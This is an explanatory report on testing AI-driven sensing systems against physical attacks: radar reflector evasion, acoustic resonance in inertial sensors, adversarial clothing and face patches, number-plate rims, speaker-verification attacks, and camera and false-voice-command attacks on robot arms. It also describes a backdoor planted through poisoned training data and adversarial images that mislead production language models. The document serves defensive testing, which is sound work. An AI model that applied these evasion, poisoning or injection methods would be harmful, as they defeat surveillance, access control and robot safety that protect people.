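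Like patch tests, microphone tests need a clean control and a random one, in this case the unaltered recording and random noise as loud as the attack. Tests of overlapping commands also need a comparison with harmless speech disguised in the same way. Sadasivan and colleagues tested disrupted transcription using audio files, and counted a disruption when the model's uncertainty about its output was unusually high. Their computed noise disrupted 63% of clips, while random noise disrupted 17%.

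Listeners should hear the sounds from the same loudspeaker and in the same place as the device does, while they do an ordinary task. The tester should ask afterwards whether they noticed anything odd, whether they understood a command, and whether they would have stopped the device. The group should include people who speak the language or dialect of the hidden command. If none of 20 listeners notices an attack, the true share of people who would notice it could still be as high as 17%.

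## Testing motion detectors and inertial sensors

A battery-powered security camera can sleep until a motion detector wakes it. If the detector misses someone, the AI model receives no picture, so a tester will find no mistake in its output. Other systems feed motion readings directly to the model. For example, a model may use a watch's sensors to work out whether the wearer is walking or has fallen.

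### How four kinds of sensor register motion

Passive infrared detectors and inertial sensors only receive signals, so Yu and colleagues would call them passive sensors. Radar and ultrasonic detectors are active because they send out a signal and measure its reflection.

A passive infrared detector usually has two heat-sensitive elements whose signals cancel each other, behind a lens that divides the room into zones. A warm body that crosses the zones affects one element before the other, which makes the voltage swing. If the whole room warms up, both elements change together and the detector ignores it. The swing depends on the contrast between the body and the background, which is roughly proportional to

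$$T_{\text{body}}^4 - T_{\text{room}}^4,$$

with temperatures in kelvin. For clothing at 30 °C, the contrast in a 28 °C room is only about a fifth of that in a 20 °C room, so a detector that passes in winter may fail in a heatwave.

Most radar and ultrasonic motion detectors use the Doppler effect, which changes the frequency of a reflection from a moving object by

$$\Delta f = \frac{2 v f}{c}.$$

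Here $v$ is the object's speed towards the detector, $f$ is the transmitted frequency and $c$ is the speed of the wave. A person approaching at 1 metre per second shifts 40 kHz ultrasound by about 233 Hz and a 60 GHz radar wave by 400 Hz. A person walking in a circle around the detector hardly shifts either. Passive infrared detectors, by contrast, respond best to someone crossing their view and worst to someone walking straight at them. Testers therefore need to try both paths with every detector.

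| Sensor | Why it may miss a movement | Why it may report a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Passive infrared | Low contrast, a barrier such as glass, very slow movement, saturation | Warm air, a moving patch of sunlight |
| Radar | Little movement towards or away from it, absorbing material, interference | A fan, movement behind a thin wall, artificial reflections |
| Ultrasonic | Soft materials that absorb the echo, strong ultrasound that drowns it | Draughts, hissing air, another source of ultrasound |
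| Inertial | Interference that swamps the true reading | Vibration, or sound that makes its moving part resonate |

### When the detector decides whether the model sees anything

For a camera that sleeps between triggers, the chance of a correct report is

$$P(\text{report}) = P(\text{trigger}) \times P(\text{person in frame} \mid \text{trigger}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{person in frame}).$$

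Suppose the motion sensor detects 80% of visitors, the camera starts in time to record 90% of those, and the model is correct for 98% of the people recorded. The system then reports about 71% of visitors correctly, although the model's test score is 98%. Start-up time matters because someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres during a two-second start-up and may have left the camera's view before it records.

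A tester should record continuously with a second camera and compare the recording with the system's log, because an empty log could mean either that nobody came or that the detector failed. Testing a real visit just after a false trigger is also useful, since some devices pause before they respond again.

Some alarm detectors combine infrared with radar and report movement only when both respond. This reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely. If each sensor independently detects 90% of visitors, both detect 81% of them, and at least one detects 99%. An attacker has to defeat only one of the two sensors to avoid being reported by such a detector.

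### What alarm standards test

In Europe, EN 50131-2-2 sets the tests for passive infrared detectors in intruder alarms, and related standards cover radar and combined detectors. Detectors fall into four grades, and the higher grades are meant to resist more skilled intruders. Laboratories check that the detector detects a person walking at specified speeds, and that disturbances such as air currents and car headlights do not trigger it.

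Grade 3 and 4 detectors must also report *masking*, which is when something covers or blocks the detector's window. The laboratory puts sheets, films and coatings on the window or just in front of it, and the detector must report the masking within three minutes. Grade 4 detectors must also report an obstruction farther away if it cuts their range by more than half.

These tests leave out much of what matters for an AI system. Grades 1 and 2 do not require masking detection, and a detector can pass at the higher grades without reporting a blockage that lasts less than three minutes. The walking tests use a person who is not trying to hide from the sensor. They also stop at the detector's alarm signal, so they do not show whether a camera woke in time or whether its model recognised the person. The detector inside a home camera often has no alarm grade.

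### Hiding from radar

Many radars measure both distance and speed, and sort reflections into a grid with one cell for each combination of the two. To decide whether a cell contains an object, the software compares it with the cells around it. A common rule sets the threshold at

$$\mathcal{T} = N\big(P_{\text{fa}}^{-1/N} - 1\big)\, I_{\text{avg}},$$

where $N$ is the number of surrounding cells, $I_{\text{avg}}$ is their average strength and $P_{\text{fa}}$ is the accepted chance of a false alarm in an empty cell. With 56 surrounding cells and a chance of 0.00001, the threshold is about 12.8 times the average. If the average is 1 and a person's reflection has a strength of 40, the radar detects the person. If other reflections raise the average to 4, the threshold rises to about 51 and the person disappears, although their own reflection is as strong as before.

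In *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection*, Akinwale, Gao and colleagues (2025) exploited this rule by having the intruder carry rotating metal reflectors costing less than $100. The table shows how often the radar reported no moving object, neither the intruder nor the reflectors.

| Intruder | Frames with nothing reported |
|---|---|
| Robot without reflectors | 0% |
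| Robot with reflectors, car park | 44.2% |
| Robot with reflectors, corridor | 34% |
| Person with reflectors, car park | 14.8% |
| Person with reflectors and absorbing foam, car park | 39.3% |

These rates are too low to get an intruder past a simple alarm. The radar recorded 40 frames per second and the robot's approach in the car park took about 17 seconds, so the radar still reported something in roughly 370 of about 670 frames. The attack is a greater threat to a system that waits for many consecutive detections before it wakes a camera. Akinwale's team did not report how long the gaps between detections lasted, so a tester should measure the longest gap.

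The radar's settings changed the result considerably. At the same distance resolution, the share of frames in which the radar reported nothing ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the speed resolution. Using the median of the surrounding cells to set the threshold, instead of their average, nearly eliminated the effect. The attacker had to know the radar's position and detection settings. A software update that changes those settings is a reason to repeat the test.

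### False activities in radar and Wi-Fi data

Some radar systems pass their data to a model that labels what a person is doing. According to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), most earlier attacks on radio-based activity recognition changed the data digitally. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (2025), Bi, Singha and colleagues instead used a small metal plate worn on the body. This is a *backdoor* attack, in which the attacker first adds altered examples to the training data so that the model learns to give a chosen wrong label whenever the plate is present.

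The plate produced the chosen label in 84% of trials, and in 82% when it was under clothing. The system recognised only six hand gestures, at distances of up to 2 metres. The poisoning reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary gestures from 99.4% to between 90% and 95%, which a careful operator might notice. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026) describes attacks that change only the training labels. Both kinds of attack depend on access to the training data, so a buyer should ask where the supplier's recordings came from.

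Wi-Fi receivers measure how radio waves reach them, and software can infer movement or breathing from the changes. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack that records real events and reproduces their effect on the radio waves with a panel of electronically controlled reflectors. When the panel reproduced a recording of a person taking 10 breaths per minute, three published breathing monitors estimated 9.8 to 10.2. In a separate test, a classifier trained only on genuine recordings gave faked activities the intended label in 58% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

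A better classifier would not solve this problem, because the receiver measures the waves accurately and the model interprets them correctly. But the experiments assume that nobody moves during the attack, and the panel cannot remove the room's existing reflections. The experiments show that an attacker can make an empty room appear occupied, but they do not show that a real person can avoid detection. For radar, *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) describes passive surfaces that can create ghost targets or hide real ones by suppressing their reflections.

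### Resonance and aliasing in inertial sensors

An accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass shifts and the chip converts the shift into a voltage. A gyroscope keeps its mass vibrating, and any rotation pushes the mass sideways by an amount that the chip measures. A mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$ has a natural frequency

$$f_0 = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}.$$

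Sound at this frequency pushes the mass at the right moment in every swing, so even a small pressure can build up a large movement. Through this effect, called resonance, sound can also blur a picture by disturbing the camera's stabiliser.

The vibration is usually far too fast to pass for a real movement, and a filter should remove it before the converter measures the voltage. If the filter lets some of it through, aliasing can turn it into a slow movement. A vibration of frequency $f$, sampled $f_s$ times a second, appears at

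$$f_{\text{alias}} = \lvert f - k f_s \rvert,$$

where $k$ is now the whole number nearest to $f/f_s$. For a vibration of 5,010 Hz and 200 samples a second, $f/f_s$ is 25.05, so $k$ is 25 and the apparent frequency is $5{,}010 - 5{,}000 = 10$ Hz. Between two samples the mass completes 25 full swings and one twentieth of another. The converter misses the full swings and records only the twentieth, so the mass seems to take 20 samples, or a tenth of a second, to swing once.

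Software that processes the sensor's output can't filter out the false 10 Hz signal without also removing real movements at that frequency. But the attack is harder to carry out because small changes in the sampling rate greatly change the result.

| Vibration | Actual samples per second | Apparent movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Hz | 200 | Constant |
| 5,010 Hz | 200 | 10 Hz |
| 5,010 Hz | 200.1 | 7.5 Hz |
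| 5,010 Hz | 199.8 | 15 Hz |

A drift of 0.1% in a sensor's sampling rate is enough to make the false movement 50% faster. Tu, Lin and colleagues write in *Injected and Delivered* that few earlier researchers gained effective control over sensors inside real devices, partly because they overlooked this drift. Defenders can exploit the attack's sensitivity to timing by randomising when the sensor takes samples.

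Testers can identify a false movement by changing the sampling rate, because the frequency of an alias depends on that rate. If they raise it from 200 Hz to 210 Hz, a real 10 Hz movement stays at 10 Hz, but the alias of a 5,010 Hz vibration moves from 10 Hz to 30 Hz.

### Experiments on drones and accelerometers

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues played sound at 15 kinds of gyroscope from a loudspeaker 10 centimetres away, and seven resonated. The datasheets did not reliably predict which ones would. Three of the seven had no resonant frequency listed, and five others with a listed frequency did not resonate in the test.

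The team then tested two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, but the team reported no such crashes for the other, so a vulnerable gyroscope does not always make it possible to crash the drone. According to Discover's *sound can knock drones out of the air*, the researchers had attached the loudspeakers to the drones. The crashes therefore do not confirm their estimate that a sound of 140 decibels could work from about 40 metres. A sound that loud can damage hearing, so a tester reproducing it needs an enclosure.

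In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues tried to use vibration to make accelerometers report chosen movements, which takes more than the disruption needed to crash a drone. Of 20 models from five manufacturers, 75% gave a false fluctuating reading because their filters let the vibration through. In 65%, the team could produce a false steady reading, as if the device were constantly accelerating. This happens when the vibration is too strong for the amplifier, which cuts off more of the swing on one side than on the other. The average is then no longer zero, and even a good filter preserves it.

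The team used a $5 loudspeaker to add 3,000 false steps an hour to a Fitbit activity tracker. In another demonstration, a phone played a music file that disturbed its own accelerometer, which caused an app that relied on the accelerometer to steer a toy car. An attacker can do this from any distance by getting the victim to play the file. A tester should therefore include the product's own loudspeaker among the sound sources.

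These results come from old chips, and newer ones may have better filters. In *Un-Rocking Drones*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) list shielding, circuit changes and different sampling rates among the known remedies and note that all three require hardware changes. The test is therefore most useful before a manufacturer chooses a chip.

### Language models that read motion data

Language models can also describe activity from inertial readings, and *SensingAgents* (2026) uses several of them together to do this. The models often interpret the raw numbers poorly, so *On-device Large Multi-modal Agent for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) converted the readings into statistical features written as text. It also found that smaller models tended to produce explanations that did not match the real activity.

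Evidence about attacks on these systems is limited. In *AegisAgent*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe their study as the first systematic one. They report that 15 kinds of attack reduced accuracy on three motion datasets from 85–92% to 45–53%, and that ordinary text filters restored only about 5 percentage points of the lost accuracy.

Those figures are little evidence of how a loudspeaker would affect a nearby smartwatch, because the experiment involved no physical interference with a sensor. The system tested generates artificial motion recordings from written descriptions and trains a classifier on them. The attacker could alter the system's text and data directly, and even a spelling mistake or a near-synonym in a description counted as an attack. The experiment therefore measures how corrupted text damages training.

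A physical attack would also have a narrower effect than most prompt injections. When software reduces the readings to numbers in a fixed template, an attacker can change those numbers with false vibrations but has no obvious way to add an instruction. The attacker might still make a motionless person seem to be walking, which would be dangerous if the system is supposed to call for help after a fall.

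A tester can check for this by recording a clamped device with and without the sound and giving both recordings to the model. A third recording, with random noise of the same strength added, serves as the control, as in the patch and microphone tests. The tester should also save the text features that the model receives. A false report of walking arose before the language model if the features already describe walking, and in the model itself if they describe a still device.

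## Testing whether people and vehicles can avoid identification

Software may fail to identify a visitor even when a motion detector triggers and the camera records them. Some people try to cause that failure with clothing, make-up or altered number plates. A disguise that defeats one kind of software may not affect another, so a tester has to specify the software's task before measuring anything.

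| Task | What the system decides | What may still identify the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person detection | Whether someone is in the picture, and where | Separate face software, or a human viewer |
| Face matching | Whether two pictures show the same face | Clothing, build or a number plate |
| Following between cameras | Whether the person at one camera also passed another | The face |
| Plate reading | Where the plate is and what it says | The car's model and colour, or the driver's face |
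| Speaker verification | Whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker | The words spoken, or the phone number |

The tasks also depend on one another. Software that follows people usually works on the boxes that a person detector draws, so if the detector misses someone, the software has nothing to compare for that person.

### How disguises affect the software

Face and voice systems turn each recording into an embedding and accept a match when

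$$\cos\big(E(x_1),\,E(x_2)\big) \ge \tau,$$

where $x_1$ is the stored reference, $x_2$ is the new recording and $\tau$ is a threshold. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, separate two aims. *Dodging* makes the software miss the person's true identity, for instance by pushing the similarity to their own reference below $\tau$. *Impersonation* raises the similarity to somebody else's reference above $\tau$, which is usually harder because the change has to go in one particular direction. The product decides which aim matters. A dodged match lets a wanted person walk past a watchlist camera, but at a locked door it only keeps the door shut.

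Patterned glasses and make-up alter parts of the face that strongly affect the embedding. Infrared lamps in a hat do the same with light that people can't see. Patterned clothing mostly works on person detectors, which give each possible person a confidence score and typically report only those above 0.5. The pattern lowers the wearer's score. Thermal cameras don't detect printed colours, so clothing meant for them has to change the pattern of heat. A printed rim around a number plate can make the software locate the plate's edge incorrectly or read shapes in the rim as characters.

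### Clothing against person detectors

Researchers first fooled a person detector with a printed patch in 2019. A T-shirt from 2020 fooled the YOLOv2 detector in 57% of physical tests, according to *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026). Newer clothing covers more of the body and works from more directions. The camouflage in *AdvTiles* (2026) succeeded more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

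Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the highest evasion rate against a single detector, in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. They printed a shirt and trousers and filmed two wearers turning in a circle about 4 metres from the camera. Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015, missed the wearers in 96% of frames, and in at least 65% when any one of nine defences was added. The rates are all multiples of 1/128, so the test probably used about 128 frames of the two wearers.

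The same experiment shows how closely a pattern's success depends on the model it was designed against. A version of the detector trained on altered images missed the wearers in only 5% of frames when their clothes were designed against the ordinary detector, but in 65% when the design took several defended versions into account. A buyer who hears that a detector resisted "adversarial clothing" should ask which detector the clothing was designed against.

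For thermal cameras, the best evidence is in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), because the same volunteers wore three kinds of clothing in the same positions. Indoors, YOLOv9 missed them in 7% of cases when they wore ordinary clothes, 27% when they wore a random pattern and 80% when they wore the adversarial clothes. Outdoors, the rates were 8%, 23% and 77%. In both settings, the miss rate was about 54 percentage points higher with the adversarial clothes than with the random pattern.

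Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, made a T-shirt that looks plain black until heating pads warm it. Within 50 seconds, a pattern appears that interferes with visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time. They report success above 80%, at up to 30 metres and within 35 degrees, but they support the distance and angle limits only with example frames and give no success rates for them. In a digital test on street photographs, their patches hid people from visible-light detectors in only 38% to 54% of cases. The garments used the ten patches that had done best digitally, which may explain part of the difference. The experiments tested only detection, so they don't show whether face recognition software would have identified the wearer.

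A per-frame success rate also makes a disguise look more effective than it is, because the wearer, like a hidden road sign, has to go undetected in every frame. If frames are independent, a wearer with a 96% chance of evading detection in each one has about a 5% chance of going undetected for three seconds at 25 frames per second. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) describes patterns optimised frame by frame as failing to hide a walking person throughout a long video. Testers should report how many complete walks past the camera produced no alert.

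### Disguises against face matching

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, tested a grey patch worn on the forehead. They computed the patch using only similarity scores from one model, ArcFace, then tried it on another, FaceNet. Ten people walked towards a camera in one-minute videos, indoors and outdoors, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. The table also shows digital tests with simpler coverings. The digital rows count faces whose similarity score fell below the threshold, and the last row counts video frames in which the software picked the wrong person.

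| Covering on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle, digital | 2% | 16% |
| Piece of another person's forehead, digital | 6% | 68% |
| Computed patch, digital | 81% | 86% |
| Computed patch, worn by ten people | 63–72% | 92–99% |

The ArcFace results are better evidence that the computed pattern matters than the near-perfect FaceNet results, because on FaceNet an image of part of someone else's forehead achieves most of the same effect. The team reported no rate for the same ten people without a patch, and it did not test a commercial system.

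*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) also found FaceNet vulnerable, this time to simple stripes and chevrons that people can paint on their own faces. In simulation, one chevron pattern in a restricted set of colours cut FaceNet's accuracy to 4%, while two newer models still recognised 83% and 71% of faces. The team then took 1,120 photographs of 20 people wearing three patterns. The paint often failed to prevent a match, although some wearers could no longer unlock their phones. The simulation overestimated the effect but mostly ranked the patterns and models in the right order, so it can help testers choose which patterns to try, but they still need to test them on real faces.

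An attacker trying to get past access control usually has to impersonate someone, and must also get past software that checks for a live, undisguised face. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes a method, based on a nineteenth-century stage illusion, that places a reflection between the face and the camera. It deceived five open-source face recognition models and, with varying success, got past three detectors of fake faces and four detectors of blended ones. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) includes 3D-printed faces that evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. An attack has to beat the face matcher and the liveness check in the same attempt, so a product test should run them together.

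### Following and searching for people by description

Software that follows people between cameras compares their whole appearance, including clothing. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025) describes an attack on such software that uses text descriptions of people's attributes. A physical test of a patterned shirt needs to compare pictures of the wearer both with earlier pictures in ordinary clothes and with pictures of the same shirt from other cameras. The pattern may prevent a match with the earlier pictures but shift the embedding in much the same way at every camera, so that two sightings of the shirt still match each other.

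Newer surveillance products can pass video to a vision-language model, which describes the footage or searches it for, say, "a man with a red rucksack". In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether older methods work on such models. They adapted three patch attacks designed for visible and infrared detectors, pasted the resulting patches into images and asked six models for captions. Another model scored the captions from 0 to 100, and the table shows the average number of points lost across the six models.

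| Added to the picture | Points lost, visible images | Points lost, infrared images |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| UNIPatch | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| CDUPatch | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| TOUAP | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| The team's new logo attack | 11.3 | 14.8 |

On visible images, the adapted attacks did little more damage than a random patch, and one did less. They had a small advantage on infrared images. The team had recomputed the patches for image classification, so an old shirt printed to fool a detector would probably do no better. Old patterns could still work against a product that runs a conventional person detector first and sends the vision-language model only what that detector finds.

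The logo attack kept a familiar logo's outline and changed its colours, size and position. It did more damage, but the team optimised it separately for each pair of images, which nobody could do with a shirt printed in advance. All six captioning models are at least two years old. A lower caption score also doesn't mean the person disappeared from the description. On average, the captions mentioned the attacker's chosen false object in 30% of visible images and 41% of infrared ones, but a caption that mentions a false object, such as an umbrella, can still mention the person.

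Adversarial images can still mislead current models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered image files to mislead production models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. Attacks meant to cause a false identification or hide sexual content succeeded in 22% to 100% of cases across six models. However, the attacker needed control of the image file, which a person walking past somebody else's camera does not have.

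An unusual shirt may even make its wearer easier to find. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in a station wear black T-shirts and one wears a shirt covered in coloured blotches. Searching for "black T-shirt" leaves 200 candidates, while searching for the blotches leaves one. *Generative Retrieval for Unsupervised Text-Based Person Search* (2026) and *Chat-Driven Text Generation and Interaction for Person Retrieval* (2025) present recent systems for finding people from text, but no published measurement seems to settle how much adversarial clothing helps or hinders such systems. A tester could film the same people in plain, ordinarily patterned and adversarial clothes, search for each person by description and record how high the correct match ranks.

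### Number plates

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, mounted a printed rim behind one car's plate without covering any of the characters. They attacked fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader to which they had full access. AI coding assistants wrote all their software, and the attack cost less than $100. They photographed the car from about 1.5 to 15 metres away in four kinds of light, and added drone pictures from higher angles.

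Compared with the bare plate, the rim reduced correct readings by 49% overall and by 60% in full sun. With a camera flash at night, it increased them by 35%. The plate reflects the flash much more strongly than the paper rim does. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the rim, which they had designed to stretch the detected area, helped the software find the plate. Many fixed plate readers supply their own infrared light, so the result in sunlight is a poor guide to how the rim would affect them. The pair did not test infrared cameras. They also compared the rim only with no rim, so it is unclear how much effect a bright, ordinary poster would have had.

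A second rim made the software output a chosen false number in 14% of readings. That number differed from the real one in only two characters, which made the task easier. This is still the more harmful attack, because another driver could be fined or stopped by police. Testers should count wrong readings separately from missing ones.

### Speaker verification

The largest public collection of attacks on speaker verification is AdvSV 2.0, which Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) describe in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*. It holds 629,735 altered recordings (about 800 hours) made with four verification models. The team played most of them through three loudspeakers and recorded them on three phones. Every attack is designed to pass one speaker off as another, so the collection is useful for testing telephone banking but not for judging whether a speaker could stay anonymous.

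In the table, the last column shows attacks optimised with a neural network that imitates playback and recording.

| Model under attack | Model used to compute the attack | As a file | Played aloud | Played aloud, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet | RawNet | 100% | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| RawNet | Three other models | 88.9% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| ECAPA | ECAPA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ECAPA | Three other models | 70.3% | 57.8% | 75.8% |

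Attacks on RawNet survived playback better when computed on other models than when computed on RawNet itself. RawNet processes the raw waveform, and attacks computed on RawNet seem to rely on detail that playback destroys. Giving the attacker white-box access to the target model therefore does not always produce the hardest over-the-air test. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the loudspeaker stood 30 centimetres from the phone in a soundproof studio.

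The team's detector of altered speech missed 11.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 11.3% of genuine recordings. At these rates, if ten of 10,000 calls were attacks, it would catch about nine and wrongly flag more than 1,100 genuine calls. It also flagged about one in five clips of genuine speech from YouTube, which has more background noise.

### Products, protests and plate laws

The Hong Kong protesters' use of lasers remains the clearest public case of people attacking sensors to avoid identification. Anti-surveillance clothing is also sold to the public. Long and colleagues cite two labels, Adversarial Fashion and Capable, but did not test their garments. A buyer needs to know which software a garment defeated, at what distance, and when it was tested, because the wearer gets no warning when it stops working.

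Laws on number plates are stricter than laws on clothing. Texas forbids coatings, stickers and lit devices that interfere with reading a plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their rim is legal there. They point to one ruling that a plate frame is not a forbidden "insignia", and to others that treated a frame as illegal only if it covered part of the text. This is their own reading of the law, and none of the cases they cite concerned a rim designed to deceive a camera. They limited the argument to Texas because the rules vary so much by place.

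### The privacy argument and its reply

The case for these disguises starts with the fact that someone who walks through a public square can't refuse to be filmed or control what happens to the pictures. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that tools for editing one's own photographs don't help with this. A protester may have good reason to fear a permanent record of attendance. The law partly reflects this concern, since the EU's AI Act bans the police from identifying people by their faces in public in real time, with exceptions for serious crime and terrorism.

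One objection to these disguises is that they work for anyone who wears them. A banned stalker can wear the same forehead patch as a protester, and face recognition also helps to find missing people and identify suspects. Long and colleagues present their T-shirt as privacy protection, but six of the seven researchers work at a Chinese military institute, and armies have other reasons to hide people from cameras. Disguises can also put the wearer or bystanders at risk. A shirt that hides someone from a surveillance camera might also hide them from a car that uses a similar detector to avoid pedestrians.

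The privacy argument is strongest for dodging in public places, where people haven't been asked for consent. It is weak for impersonation at a locked door or on a bank's phone line, where the check protects someone else's property or identity. An operator can respect that difference by testing access systems rigorously against impersonation. The operator should also ask whether a camera in a public place needs to identify people at all, since counting visitors, for example, only requires detecting people.

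## Measuring the effect on a complete system

A robot takes many pictures a second, so it may recover after misreading one, or a small error may grow until its arm hits the table. Tests of a single sensor or a single model output can't show which will happen. To find out, Lu and colleagues ran eight sensor attacks on complete robot systems in *Phantom Menace*, first in simulation and then on a real arm.

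### Eight attacks on four robot models

The team tested OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast. The simulated tests used four sets of household tasks from LIBERO. *Spatial* rearranges the same objects, *Object* varies the objects, *Goal* keeps the scene and changes the instruction, and *Long* requires several steps.

Software simulated the six camera attacks by altering the pictures at weak, medium and strong settings. The simulator represented the two microphone attacks as text, using a blank instruction for speech drowned out by ultrasound and an added order to stay still for a false voice command.

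The real arm had one camera facing the table and another on its gripper, and speech recognition software transcribed its spoken instructions. Each model tried to pick up and place a block ten times per condition. Each cell in the results table gives the share of simulated tasks completed, averaged over the four sets with camera attacks at the strong setting, followed by how many of the ten attempts on the arm succeeded.

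| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5/10 | 97%, 8/10 | 94%, 10/10 | 86%, 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%, 0/10 | 48%, 0/10 | 53%, 0/10 | 61%, 0/10 |
| Projected image | 39%, 0/10 | 93%, 1/10 | 91%, 1/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| Coloured laser bands | 6%, 0/10 | 83%, 0/10 | 76%, 3/10 | 78%, 0/10 |
| Purple stripes from interference | 46%, 0/10 | 96%, 0/10 | 93%, 6/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
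| Lost rows from interference | 2%, 0/10 | 66%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 0%, 0/10 | 45%, 0/10 | 61%, 1/10 | 68%, 0/10 |
| Instruction drowned out | 0%, 0/10 | 62%, 7/10 | 18%, 0/10 | 38%, 3/10 |
| False command added | 47%, 3/10 | 2%, 0/10 | 78%, 9/10 | 86%, 9/10 |

The strength labels are software settings and can't be used to compare attacks. Weak blur cut OpenVLA's completion rate to 5%, while medium blinding left it at 53%. Adding more purple stripes didn't consistently do more harm, since OpenVLA completed 59%, 43% and 46% of tasks at the three settings. Results also varied widely between task sets, which the averages don't show. Under strong blinding, OpenVLA-OFT completed 88% of the Spatial tasks but only 6% of the Object tasks.

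The attacks made the arm's gripper drop objects, pick up the wrong ones, collide with its surroundings or move erratically. Lu and colleagues don't say how often each happened. A completion rate doesn't distinguish an arm that stops from one that hits someone, so a tester should count stops, wrong actions and collisions separately.

### Why extra cameras seemed to help

OpenVLA did far worse than the other three models under simulated camera attacks. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the other models' use of several cameras. If the picture from above no longer shows where a bowl is, the gripper camera may still show it. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, also receives readings of the arm's position.

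This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the models also differ in training and in how they produce movements. Lu and colleagues don't state whether each attack reached one camera or both. If both pictures were equally damaged, the extra camera would be a less convincing explanation. They also suggest that π0 and π0-fast may have memorised which movements go with which scene and instruction, which would help in a familiar simulation but not in an unfamiliar kitchen.

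A tester can easily separate these explanations by running the same model with one camera's picture blanked, then the other's, then both. If the robot completes the task with both pictures blank, it is relying on memory and the test scene is too predictable.

### Why obedience raised the risk from false speech

OpenVLA-OFT was among the best models under camera attacks but by far the worst when someone added a false command. One of its components uses the instruction to adjust how the model processes the picture, so language influences its actions more strongly. This helps it follow its user, but also makes it more likely to obey anyone else whose words reach the same text input.

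π0-fast barely reacted to the false command, and one might suspect that it ignores language altogether. The Goal tasks argue against that. Without any instruction it completed 7% of them, because the scene does not reveal which task the user wants. With the true instruction followed by the false one it completed 81%, compared with 89% normally. It was therefore using the first instruction and disregarding the second. That may be luck more than judgement, since a model that attends mainly to the first sentence would also disregard a genuine order to stop.

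Lu and colleagues also argue that the two OpenVLA models are more exposed because they have language models at their core. This explanation is weaker, since they describe vision-language-action models in general as having a language model at their core.

The effect of drowning out an instruction depends heavily on the task. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 98% of the Object tasks but only 10% of the Goal tasks. The real arm had only one task, which probably explains why the same model still completed 7 of 10 trials without a usable instruction. A speech test on a robot with one possible task is weak evidence about a robot that has to choose between several.

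### Do simulation and reality agree?

Lu and colleagues report "strong alignment" between the simulated and physical results. That description is fair for false commands. The two models that resisted them in simulation completed 9 of 10 trials on the arm, and the one whose performance collapsed in simulation completed none.

The claim is hard to accept for camera attacks. Under the six strong attacks, the three models with several cameras completed an average of 74% of simulated tasks. On the arm they completed 12 of 180 trials, or 7%, and π0 accounted for 11 of those 12. π0 and π0-fast had been equally robust in simulation, at 75% each, but π0-fast completed none of its 60 trials on the arm. Both kinds of test show that attacks do damage and that blinding is among the worst, but they lead to different conclusions about how much damage attacks do and which model a buyer should choose.

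The sharpest conflict concerns lost rows. π0 completed 95.2% of the Spatial tasks in simulation and 0 of 10 trials on the arm. Chance can't explain this. If the true rate on the arm were 95.2%, ten straight failures would have a probability of

$$(1-0.952)^{10} \approx 6 \times 10^{-14}.$$

Even at π0's rate on the Long tasks, its worst set under this attack at 44.8%, the probability would be only about 0.3%.

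Differences in the tasks and tuning may explain part of the gap. In simulation, the team tuned the models on LIBERO's own data. For the arm, they collected one hour of demonstrations of one task, and a model tuned on so little data may be more fragile. But π0 and π0-fast completed every trial in which they were not attacked, so the tuning was good enough for ordinary conditions.

Real interference probably affects a complete system more than the simulation by Lu and colleagues suggests. According to the study's appendix, the simulation imitates lost rows by cutting a strip out of each picture and filling the gap with a copy of the picture's own bottom rows. At a fixed setting, the damage is the same in every frame, and nothing from an earlier frame appears. Real interference varies from frame to frame and can mix two moments in one picture, which makes it harder to work around.

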